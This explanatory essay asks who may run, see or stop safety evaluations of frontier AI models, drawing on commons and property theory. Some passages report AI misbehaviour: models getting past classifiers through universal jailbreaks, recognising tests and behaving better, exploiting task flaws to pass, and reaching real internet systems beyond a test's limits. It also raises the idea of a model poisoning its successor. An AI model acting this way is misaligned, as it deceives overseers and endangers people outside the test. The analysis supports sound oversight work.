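# Who may run, see or stop safety evaluations of powerful AI models held by a few companies

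## What is evaluated, by whom, and what can be refused

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work, in order to judge the risk it poses. A few companies, called frontier developers, own the most capable models and keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and nobody can run a model without them. Outsiders therefore need a company's cooperation to test its model before release, and the company largely decides how deep the test goes and what they may publish. Researchers, governments and the chief executive of at least one of these companies have proposed giving some of that power to others.

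### The developers and their unreleased models

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the leading frontier developers in late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three released new flagship models within ten days in November, and it also lists a new model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. None of these models can be downloaded; customers can use them only through an online interface. Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train large models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that both were among six companies that signed a White House document in September promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

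Where to end the list is a matter of judgment, and its order could change within a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The pace of releases also matters to anyone who wants to test these models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major proprietary models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and mid-November 2026, close to one a week.

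Developers use their most advanced models inside the company for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Using a model in the developer's own work, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. It carries risks that a product on sale may not. An internal model often has access to training infrastructure, the code of the next model and the safety tests, and staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public version.

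How companies use their models internally is partly known. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists coding, AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models. A model with bad aims, or one that an intruder had tampered with, could use that position to poison its successor's training data or insert exploitable flaws into code. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal deployment comes before release and shapes which products come next and how soon, while no customer or journalist is in a position to complain about it.

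Some evidence suggests that an evaluator who tests only released products may misjudge how fast the risk is growing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still have seen one jump and otherwise steady progress. That is one reader's view of a redacted report, and METR's range is wide.

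### What a safety evaluation tests

Evaluators usually give a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A capability test measures what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a "capture the flag" test that the institute uses. A model equipped with software tools succeeds if it finds a hidden item in a target computer system.

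A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests each had run on the other's public models. They had tested for self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), among other things. Anthropic reported that models from both companies showed some sycophancy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

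A safeguard test is an attempt to get past the protections around a model. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found several ways round them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the protection across many kinds of request. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

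A low score on a capability test suggests that the model is too weak to do the harm in question, provided the testers tried hard enough to draw out what it can do. A very dangerous model can still score well on a safeguard test if those particular testers failed to get past its safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, companies assess capabilities first, and if a model crosses a threshold, they add safeguards and assess those.

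Which version the evaluator tests also matters. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so a safeguard test on Fable is weak evidence about Mythos. Anthropic provides Mythos only to organisations it has approved.

None of these tests can show that a model is safe, so someone has to judge how much weight to give the results. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, thought the science too young for evaluators to certify anything, and by September 2026 the companies and outside evaluators who spoke to NPR still found it far from sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested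 and behave better during the test. Mallen nonetheless thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

### How deep the access goes

The usual terms for how deeply an evaluator can see into a model come from software testing. The definitions here follow *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

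- With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes together with its written reasoning. The internal computation stays hidden, so the evaluator can only sample the model's behaviour and hope that the sample is wide enough.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. An evaluator can use it to estimate how likely a response is without having to wait for the response to turn up.
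- White-box access covers the model's weights and internal workings in full. An evaluator can look for the internal traces of something like lying, or alter the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions never reach.

Definitions of grey-box access differ. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues include fine-tuning (further training on data the evaluator chooses). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate class called "outside-the-box", along with training data, source code, logs and helpful-only models. A promise of "grey-box access" therefore may or may not include fine-tuning, and an evaluator would do well to ask the company for a list of what it covers.

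To evaluate a model in depth, an evaluator needs access to it, information about how the developer trained and protected it, and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and treat time separately. They find that outside evaluators often get black-box access and days rather than weeks to work.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. It cut down its plan to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Under UK AISI's scheme, a few days are enough for automated tests, while a full exercise with human experts, or a study of how much the model helps people with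 a harmful task, can take several weeks.

### Five separate decisions

An evaluation involves at least five decisions, and a party can control one without controlling the rest. Saying that someone may "run" or "veto" an evaluation therefore means little unless we specify what they may start or stop.

1. Whether a test happens at all. In September 2026 NPR reported that no law made third-party evaluations compulsory, which left the matter mostly to the developers. Governments can still press. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

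2. Who does it. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an independent evaluator who works inside the developer for a period with access to staff, systems and unreleased models. OpenAI picked four organisations for a similar scheme in November, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

3. Its scope and depth: which risks the evaluator examines, on which version of the model, with what access and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". On that description the choice is the developer's.

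4. What the evaluator publishes. Anthropic gave METR wide access for its review and then removed material from the report. "We redacted a lot", wrote Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons were that the material was commercially sensitive and that it might show other companies how to go faster. By METR's account the redactions took out some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

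5. Whether the developer trains the model further, uses it or releases it in spite of the result. An evaluation informs this decision without making it. Some regulatory frameworks require a company to give its reasons for going ahead, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, but a duty to explain is a good deal weaker than a veto.

The fifth decision covers more than release. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model until January, without any incident prompting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also proposes legislation. Its principles include risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block commercial release and, Mathur reports, training and internal deployment. A regulator with power only over release would have had no authority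 over Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff could use it.

In October 2026, developers made most of the third and fourth decisions even where they had invited outsiders in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out shortly after the White House signing that the companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they investigated and what reached the public.

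### Four claimants and an invented model

Four groups claim some or all of the powers to run, see or stop safety evaluations. The developer holds the model's weights and already tests it in-house. Independent evaluators are outside people or organizations that run or review safety evaluations, such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Governments have their own testing bodies, such as UK AISI, and can make laws. The people affected by a model are its users, workers whose jobs it changes, and anyone who could be hurt in an accident or attack involving it.

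Different parties can hold the powers to run, see and stop a safety evaluation. Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, and ambulance services want to use it to sort emergency calls.

| Decision | Who holds it for Heron |
|---|---|
| Whether a test happens | The government, through a law that requires a test before any ambulance service uses Heron |
| Who does it | The company, which picks a nonprofit evaluator from a public list |
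| Scope and depth | The nonprofit, which writes the test plan and decides that it needs grey-box access |
| What the evaluator publishes | A panel of patients, which reads the full report and chooses the findings to make public |
| Whether Heron goes on sale in spite of the result | The company's board |

The government can stop Heron from going into service untested, but it has no other veto. The company cannot cancel the test, but it can pass over an evaluator it fears and sell a model that did badly. The patients' only power over the company is to embarrass it with the findings.

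Now suppose the law changes so that a regulator, instead of the board, decides whether Heron goes on sale, while the company takes over the choice of scope and depth. The government formally gains the strongest power in the table, but the company can now offer the nonprofit four days of black-box access and exclude the question of whether Heron ranks callers with strong accents too low. The regulator could still forbid the sale, but it would have very little evidence on which to base its decision.

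## Rights of access and rights of appropriation in theories of property and commons

Ownership usually involves several rights, and different people can hold them, much as the government, the nonprofit and the patients each held one of the powers over Heron. Philosophers call this the bundle theory of property. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its main support is the great variety of entitlements that the law attaches to different kinds of resource. Critics think ownership has a more definite content, namely the rights to use a thing, keep others out of it and sell it. On either view, someone can have a right to enter a place without a right to take anything from it. Scholars of fisheries and other shared resources have worked out that difference in detail.

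### Five rights in a fishery

For years scholars used "common-property resource" for resources owned by a government, by nobody, or by a community that defended them against outsiders. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) separates five rights to clear up the confusion.

- Access is the right to enter a defined physical property, such as a fishing ground.
- Withdrawal is the right to obtain the products of the resource, for example by catching fish. Other writers call this appropriation.
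- Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource, and to improve it. Fishers who keep nets to one bay and traps to another are managing.
- Exclusion is the right to decide who has access and how they may pass it on.
- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Someone who has only the rights of access and withdrawal acts under rules that others have made. The remaining three rights allow their holder to make or change those rules, or to transfer that authority to someone else. Schlager and Ostrom consider this difference crucial because whoever makes the rules decides what everyone else may do later.

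People in fisheries often hold these rights cumulatively, so Schlager and Ostrom name four positions. An authorized user has only access and withdrawal rights. Alaska's salmon and herring fishers were authorized users after 1973. A state commission decided how many permits to issue, and fishers could sell their permits but had no part in writing the rules. A claimant can also manage. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, agreed not to set nets directly in front of or behind one another's, but had no authority to keep newcomers out. A proprietor can manage and exclude. In Newfoundland, only fishermen from the local community could enter the lottery for cod-trap berths or sit on the committee that ran it. An owner can do all this and also sell the rule-making rights, as members of a lobster cooperative in Ascension Bay, Mexico, did when they sold or bartered their patches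 of the bay.

Being able to exclude others seems to benefit those who use a resource a good deal. The state of Maine owns the lobster grounds off its coast and lets anyone with a licence fish there. But in many harbours, lobstermen kept outsiders away without legal authority by cutting the ropes on their traps. Schlager and Ostrom report a comparison of three grounds that lobstermen defended well with three adjoining grounds with open boundaries. Traps on the defended grounds caught 60 percent more lobsters on average, and the men who fished there earned about $22,900 a year, against $16,400 on the open grounds. The income figures come from only 27 people, and the defended grounds may have been better to begin with. Still, it is plausible that people who can keep others out take better care of a resource because they will collect the benefit themselves.

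Schlager and Ostrom call a right de facto when no authority recognises it, and de jure when a court would probably uphold it. A de facto right can disappear quickly. Fishers in Valença, Brazil, had divided their estuary by type of gear and drew lots for the order in which they used each spot. This worked for decades because no one else wanted to fish there. Then wealthy local people used government loans to buy nylon nets and sent in hired crews, and the established fishers had no legal power to stop them. Fights and shootings followed, and overfishing eventually led people to abandon the fishery.

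In principle, a person could hold a right of access and no other right. Schlager and Ostrom mention this possibility in a footnote and add that it rarely occurs in practice. That makes sense for a fishery, which few people want to enter only to look, but a safety evaluator wants to do roughly that with an AI model.

### Shared knowledge and the people who make its rules

Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, adapted the list for digital resources such as a university's online archive of research papers. Their version has seven rights. Access now includes enjoying "nonsubtractive benefits", which leave no less for anyone else. Withdrawal becomes extraction, and management becomes "management/participation", while exclusion and alienation stay much as they were. The two new rights are contribution (adding content) and removal (taking one's own work back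 out). A lecturer might deposit a paper, download someone else's and later take her own down without having any say in how the archive works.

Management/participation has the old definition of management, which is regulating how people use the resource and improving it. Participating in this sense means helping to make the rules, so a chance to give an opinion would not be enough.

Hess and Ostrom also distinguish among the facility that stores knowledge (such as a library), the artifacts in it (such as books) and the ideas that the artifacts express. Two people may have to take turns with a printed book, but one person's use of an idea doesn't limit another's. Economists therefore call ideas nonrival goods.

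Madison, Strandburg and Frischmann (2019), in *Knowledge commons*, use "commons" for a way of governing a resource in which a group of people share access to it or use of it. By this definition, knowledge is a commons only when it is governed in this way, so a formula that a company keeps in a safe is not one.

Someone also has to decide who may make the rules. Hess and Ostrom call this the constitutional level. In their example of a university library, the university's charter gives the library's administration the authority to make policy.

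Ostrom had earlier looked for what long-lasting fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures had in common, and *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight design principles. Among them are that boundaries are clear, penalties start small, and most people affected by the everyday rules can help change them. She also found that the monitors, who watch both the resource's condition and users' behaviour, were either users themselves or accountable to users.

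The 1992 paper suggests why these arrangements might help. Local fishers know where fish spawn and which boats get in each other's way, which a government official would find prohibitively expensive to learn. People who did not help write a rule are also less likely to accept it, and may treat enforcement as a game. In the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon in Turkey, members of the fishing cooperative patrolled the boundary themselves and caught three outside boats in 1983. Because they paid for the patrols and kept the fish, they had good reason to patrol well and avoid needless expense.

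Ostrom's principles describe institutions that lasted, but they do not establish that anyone has a moral right to take part. Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* also points out that it is unclear how far the principles apply to things that people can copy without limit, because Ostrom studied limited physical resources.

### Permission, claim and power

A fisher's "right of access" might be a permission that the owner can cancel at any time, or one that the fisher can enforce in court if someone blocks access. The American jurist Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, thought that lawyers confused such cases because they used the word "right" for all of them. He distinguished four relations, each between two parties.

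| What one party has | What the other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | A landowner can require a neighbour to stay off her land |
| A liberty (Hohfeld prefers "privilege") | No claim | She may walk on the land herself, and the neighbour cannot object |
| A power | A liability | A buyer who accepts her offer to sell binds her to the sale |
| An immunity | No power | She keeps her land even if a stranger tries to sell it |

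Hohfeld illustrates a bare permission with the owners of a shrimp salad, who tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to leave him alone. The man has a liberty to eat the salad, so he wrongs nobody by doing so. But he has no claim that anyone let him eat it, so an owner may hold the dish too tightly for him to get at the food. A licence to enter land is similar. Hohfeld quotes a judge who held that a licence holder gains no interest in the land, however long he uses it.

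The difference between a permission and a claim would have mattered to SecureBio, which agreed with OpenAI on five days of access to the Astra model and got four. If OpenAI had only given permission, it did no legal wrong by ending access a day early, but if SecureBio had a claim to five days, OpenAI still owed it the fifth.

In Hohfeld's account, a traveller who asks for a room and offers payment puts the innkeeper under a duty to take him in. The innkeeper owes the traveller nothing before then, but can prevent the duty from arising only by going out of business. A qualified outside evaluator could hold a similar power over an AI company. The company would owe no access until the evaluator applied, and would then have to provide it.

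A contract can also make a permission harder to withdraw. If a landowner offers to sell land worth $15,000 for $10,000, the buyer's power to accept is worth about $5,000 to him, but the owner can normally revoke the offer before the buyer accepts. A buyer who has paid for an option has both the power to buy and an immunity against losing that power before the option expires. An evaluator would have similar protection if its contract barred the developer from ending a test early.

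A claim to access has little effect if nobody enforces it. Hess and Ostrom distinguish "rules-in-use", which people know and enforce, from "rules-in-form", which exist only in statutes, contracts or procedures. A law that gave evaluators access but no regulator to complain to might well be only a rule-in-form.

### Exclusion and the right not to be excluded

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson objected to treating all property as private. *C.B. Macpherson on the margins* (The Rabble and the Common, 2024) quotes his definition of private property as a guarantee that an individual can exclude others from the use or benefit of something. Common property guarantees each individual that nobody will exclude him. Someone who walks through a public park is therefore exercising her own property right, in Macpherson's sense, rather than relying on the city's generosity.

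A right not to be excluded allows people to enter without determining what they may take. Stern (2024), in *What is the Right to Exclude and Why Does It Matter?*, defines a right to exclude as any claim that other people refrain from some use of a particular thing, so an owner can have a right to exclude people from one use but not another. For example, a city may have to let everyone into a park but can still forbid them to pick the flowers.

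Katz argues in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law* that the defining feature of ownership is the owner's exclusive right to set the agenda for a thing, not the right to keep people out. A farmer whose field has a public footpath across it still decides whether to plant wheat or keep sheep. If Katz is right, a duty to admit inspectors takes less from an owner than it first appears to, provided that the inspectors do not start deciding what the thing is for.

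In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant distinguishes a right to visit a foreign country from a right to stay there. He argues that strangers may present themselves without their hosts treating them as enemies, because humanity possesses the earth's surface in common. The earth is a globe, so people cannot scatter without limit and must eventually tolerate one another. The hosts may still turn a visitor away if they can do so without causing his death, and a visitor who wants to live among them as a guest needs a special agreement. Kant was partly criticizing European trading powers, which he said treated visiting a country as the same thing as conquering it.

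### Locke on taking things into ownership

Kant's visitor takes nothing away, but John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone in common. He argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so someone who gathers apples in a forest makes them his by mixing his labour with them. But he must not let the apples spoil, and he must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition that later philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Someone who takes a long drink from a river easily meets the proviso, since a whole river remains for others.

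Locke argued that people could gather food from the commons without anyone's permission, because they would have starved in the midst of plenty if they had had to wait for the consent of all mankind.

The proviso is hard to satisfy once people have claimed all the good land. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), read it more loosely, as requiring only that nobody end up worse off than if the thing had stayed in common use. Suppose each household in a village draws ten litres of water a day from an open spring. One villager fences the spring, installs a pump and sells the water, and every other household can now afford twelve litres and is otherwise no worse off. He passes Nozick's test even if he becomes far richer than his neighbours. According to Spitz's *Left-Wing Libertarianism*, Nozick rejected stricter, egalitarian versions because he thought they would make every appropriation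 depend on unanimous approval, which would leave self-ownership with no practical effect.

### Joint ownership and the price of a veto

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, examined more closely the arrangement that Locke and Nozick had dismissed. He calls land commonly owned if nobody owns it and anyone may use it without asking. Under joint ownership, everybody owns the land together, which Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, describes as each person having an equal say over what to do with it. With only two owners, an equal say amounts to a veto for each.

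The essay's sequel, Cohen's *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality: Part II* (1986), describes a world with two inhabitants: Able, who can farm, and Infirm, who cannot produce anything. Each owns himself, and they own the land jointly. Both are rational and care only about their own welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that each needs ten units of food a day to survive and that Able can produce thirty.

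Under common ownership of the land, Able can start ploughing at once and keep all thirty units, and Infirm eats only if Able chooses to feed him. Under joint ownership, Able needs Infirm's agreement, and without it nobody farms and both die. Neither will accept less than ten units, so ten of the thirty remain to bargain over. If they are equally good bargainers, they will probably split those ten evenly and end up with fifteen each, although Able does all the work.

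Cohen argues that Able's larger contribution does not by itself entitle him to a larger share. He compares the case to two people, one with $100 and the other with $1, who want to buy something together that costs $101. They need the last dollar as much as the hundred, so the richer buyer cannot insist on a larger share just because he puts in more. Similarly, Able's skill increases the amount of food, but Infirm can prevent any from being produced.

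The result depends on what each would have without an agreement. Give Able a private garden that would yield fourteen units a day if he gave up on the shared land and worked there instead. He now refuses any deal that leaves him with less than fourteen. Infirm still needs ten, so only six units remain to divide, and an even division gives Able seventeen and Infirm thirteen. In general, if the shared land yields T, Able's minimum is a and Infirm's is i, an even division of the rest gives:

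Able: a + (T − a − i) / 2

Infirm: i + (T − a − i) / 2

If the garden yields twenty units, Infirm's share falls to the ten he needs to stay alive. If it yields more, Able has no reason to make a deal with him.

Infirm may have no opinion about ploughing. He uses his veto to get food, and he could use a veto over where to put a fence in the same way. Anyone whose consent is necessary can ask for something unrelated in return.

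Cohen used joint ownership to test whether people could fully own themselves while sharing the world equally, and he thought it failed. People can do almost nothing without using some part of the external world, so someone who needs permission to use any of it does not really control his own life. But Cohen also used this point against Nozick, who regards a worker with no property as a self-owner even though that worker cannot use the means of production without an employer's permission. If needing an employer's consent is compatible with self-ownership, it is hard to see why needing Infirm's consent would not be.

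### The rights in an AI model

A model is very unlike a lobster ground, but each of Schlager and Ostrom's rights has a recognisable counterpart.

| Right | In a fishery | In an AI model | Who usually holds it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Querying the model; inspecting its weights and internal records | Customers may query released models; some invited evaluators see more |
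| Withdrawal | Catching fish | Keeping outputs; distilling the model; copying the weights | Customers may keep outputs; the developer keeps the weights to itself |
| Management | Setting rules on gear and seasons | Setting safeguards; training the model further | The developer |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may fish | Choosing the evaluators and customers, and the terms on which they enter | Mostly the developer |
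| Alienation | Selling the right to make the rules | Selling control of the model; publishing the weights comes close | The developer |

The withdrawal row covers takings of very different sizes. Keeping one answer is like taking one fish. Distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first one's answers, may take a great many. Copying the weights takes the whole model, the equivalent of the fishing ground itself, though the original stays in place.

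Ordinary sales do not count as alienation, because a subscriber gets access and some withdrawal, like the Alaskan fisher with a permit, but no authority over the safeguards or over who else may use the model. Publishing the weights without conditions resembles what Hohfeld calls abandonment, in which an owner gives up her own rights in a thing and anybody may then take it. The developer's power of exclusion ends rather than passing to someone else.

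An evaluator does not fit well into any of Schlager and Ostrom's four positions, which range from authorized user to owner. An authorized user of a fishery may enter it and take fish. An evaluator with white-box access would see far more of a model than a customer does, but ought to take less. The five rights can still describe an evaluator, because Schlager and Ostrom treat them as independent.

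Evaluators also enter mostly by permission, since no law required outside evaluations as of September 2026. Accenture's position inside Anthropic resembles that of Kant's guest, who stays under a special agreement. A legal claim to access would go well beyond what Kant gave his visitor, whom the hosts could usually send away. It would be closer to the traveller's power over the innkeeper.

A government that can forbid a developer to release a model, but not to deploy it internally, can block only part of what the developer wants. The developer can still use the model to write code and do research, so it has less reason to make concessions than a company that cannot use its model at all.

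### Looking, learning and taking

A fishery needs limits because each catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. Evaluations do not deplete a model, since a thousand evaluators could query it without changing its weights. They would take up the company's computing time and staff time, which may be a reason to make some of them wait but is a weak reason to refuse them all.

An inspector can take information away just by learning it. A warden can check a departing visitor's boat for lobsters, but nobody can check what an engineer remembers after reading how a company trains its models. The company can still use its method, since ideas are nonrival, but it is no longer the only one that can. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report.

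A legal duty can allow someone to look at a thing but not take it, even when no physical barrier prevents the taking. In one of Hohfeld's variations, a man owns a salad but has promised a neighbour that he will never eat it. The neighbour must still leave it alone, and the man has lost only his liberty, as against that neighbour, to eat it. An evaluator could likewise have a claim to see a company's training records and a duty not to use or repeat what is in them. How well such a duty would work depends partly on whether anyone would notice a breach.

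Evaluators need slightly more than access. They also need a right to take out their findings, even if these amount only to the conclusion that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, because a duty of complete silence would defeat the purpose of the evaluation. Separating findings from trade secrets is difficult, since one sentence can contain both. Hess and Ostrom's right of removal would not obviously cover Anthropic's redactions, because it applies to a person's own contributions and the report was METR's. Anthropic could reply that the secrets in the report were its own.

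Ostrom's principle about monitors is also harder to apply to a model. Lobstermen who ignore their harbour's rules will sooner or later catch fewer lobsters, so it makes sense for their monitors to answer to them. A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards may lose little, while a cyberattack victim who has never used the model loses a great deal. Hess and Ostrom acknowledge that the community around shared knowledge is much harder to identify than the one around a fishery. If an AI model's monitors should answer to its community, that community could be the developer, its customers or everyone at risk, and these groups may want different things from a test. An ambulance service that has paid for Heron may want a quick approval, while a caller with a strong accent would rather wait for another round of testing.

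## The view that the developer decides

Frontier developers hold most of the power to exclude others from their models, and on one view they should keep it. Each company would still invite outside evaluators, but would choose whom to invite, when, and how much to show them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety work. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a joint declaration from September 2026 in which leaders of six technology companies endorsed a similar principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

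### The developers' case

A company that builds and sells a model has to answer to its customers, its shareholders and possibly the courts if the model causes harm, so it has a reason to find faults before they do damage. An outside evaluator who wrongly clears or condemns a model usually has less to lose. It seems fair that the company, which has more at stake, should decide how to avoid mistakes.

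The developer also knows the model best. The Frontier Model Forum says that "Internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and this knowledge can make a large difference to test results. A model working through a long task relies on a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better in the company's simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved the relevant parts of its earlier work. An evaluator who left that feature out would have underestimated the model. Results also depend on the token budget. In one UK AISI test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still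 rising at the higher limit.

These examples show that evaluators need the developer's advice, but not that the developer should choose the evaluators. UK AISI, an outsider, made the finding about budgets. METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

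A developer can test early and often, because its staff can examine a model while it is still in training. An outsider first needs a contract, secure access and some explanation of what the model is. This argument for letting the developer decide is weaker when the company's own timetable leaves outsiders little time, as it may have done when SecureBio got four days with Astra.

Developers also have secrets to protect. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to prove they can handle sensitive access before they get any. Model weights need particular care because the developer cannot take back a stolen copy. The Forum adds that few organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments, so a general right of access might let in many that cannot.

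An evaluator may also work for a developer's rivals. Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, tests the models of OpenAI and other companies. Its staff could unintentionally let what they learn from one client shape their advice to another. This risk is a good reason for strict confidentiality, but it is not evidence of a leak.

Outside testers' security can also fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at UK AISI and Irregular and reached real systems on the internet. But OpenAI was dealing with its own security incident at the time, involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it is hard to conclude that models are safer when only developers test them. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation and monitoring, and did not propose to stop using them.

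### How an invitation works

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company brings in outsiders and reproduces parts of its contracts. Together with the 2026 playbook, it gives a fairly full account of OpenAI's standing practice.

1. Selection. OpenAI invites the assessors and decides what kind of work it wants. Some apply their own tests to risks such as cyberattacks or deception. Others review OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to check this work over several weeks rather than repeat it, because few organisations have the necessary equipment. OpenAI also invites individual experts. One panel tried out biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice.

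2. Confidentiality agreement. Assessors sign one before they see anything private. In the published excerpts, confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract, as well as whatever OpenAI discloses.

3. Access. By default, assessors get models that OpenAI intends for the public. If a test requires more, OpenAI may provide early checkpoints (versions saved before the model is finished), helpful-only models, or reasoning traces, which record the steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. Such traces can change how a result looks. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, and it still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of those samples its traces contained clear signs that it suspected a test.

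4. Testing. Assessors who run independent evaluations use their own methods. Since May 2026 OpenAI has asked those who measure capabilities to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its own harness for coding, and it gives them advice on getting the model's best performance.

5. Payment. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result.

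6. Review of the draft. The assessor submits anything it wants to publish, and OpenAI has to approve it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The contracts thus let OpenAI veto publication for any reason. One excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on a model version that the public can already use. That would help a scholar studying that version, but not an evaluator who found something alarming in an earlier checkpoint. In Hohfeld's terms, an assessor who has done the work probably has a claim to the fee but only a permission to publish the findings. OpenAI often gives permission, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments after its review.

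### Rivals as evaluators

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a different arrangement, in which each tested the other's models. A rival has the skills and computing power that many independent evaluators lack, and has no reason to test leniently. But a developer wants to keep its secrets from rivals more than from any other outsider. The two companies limited that problem by testing models that were already public, so the tests came too late to inform the decisions to release them.

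Testing each other's models did not clearly become a regular practice for the two companies. Three months later, OpenAI named METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular and the American and British government institutes among its outside partners, but no competing developer. When both companies signed the White House document in September 2026, they agreed to meet the other signatories regularly to develop safety standards, but not to test one another's models.

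### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page document that uses the administration's new name for AI. According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Each company undertakes to do four things:

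- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves;
- empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
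- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

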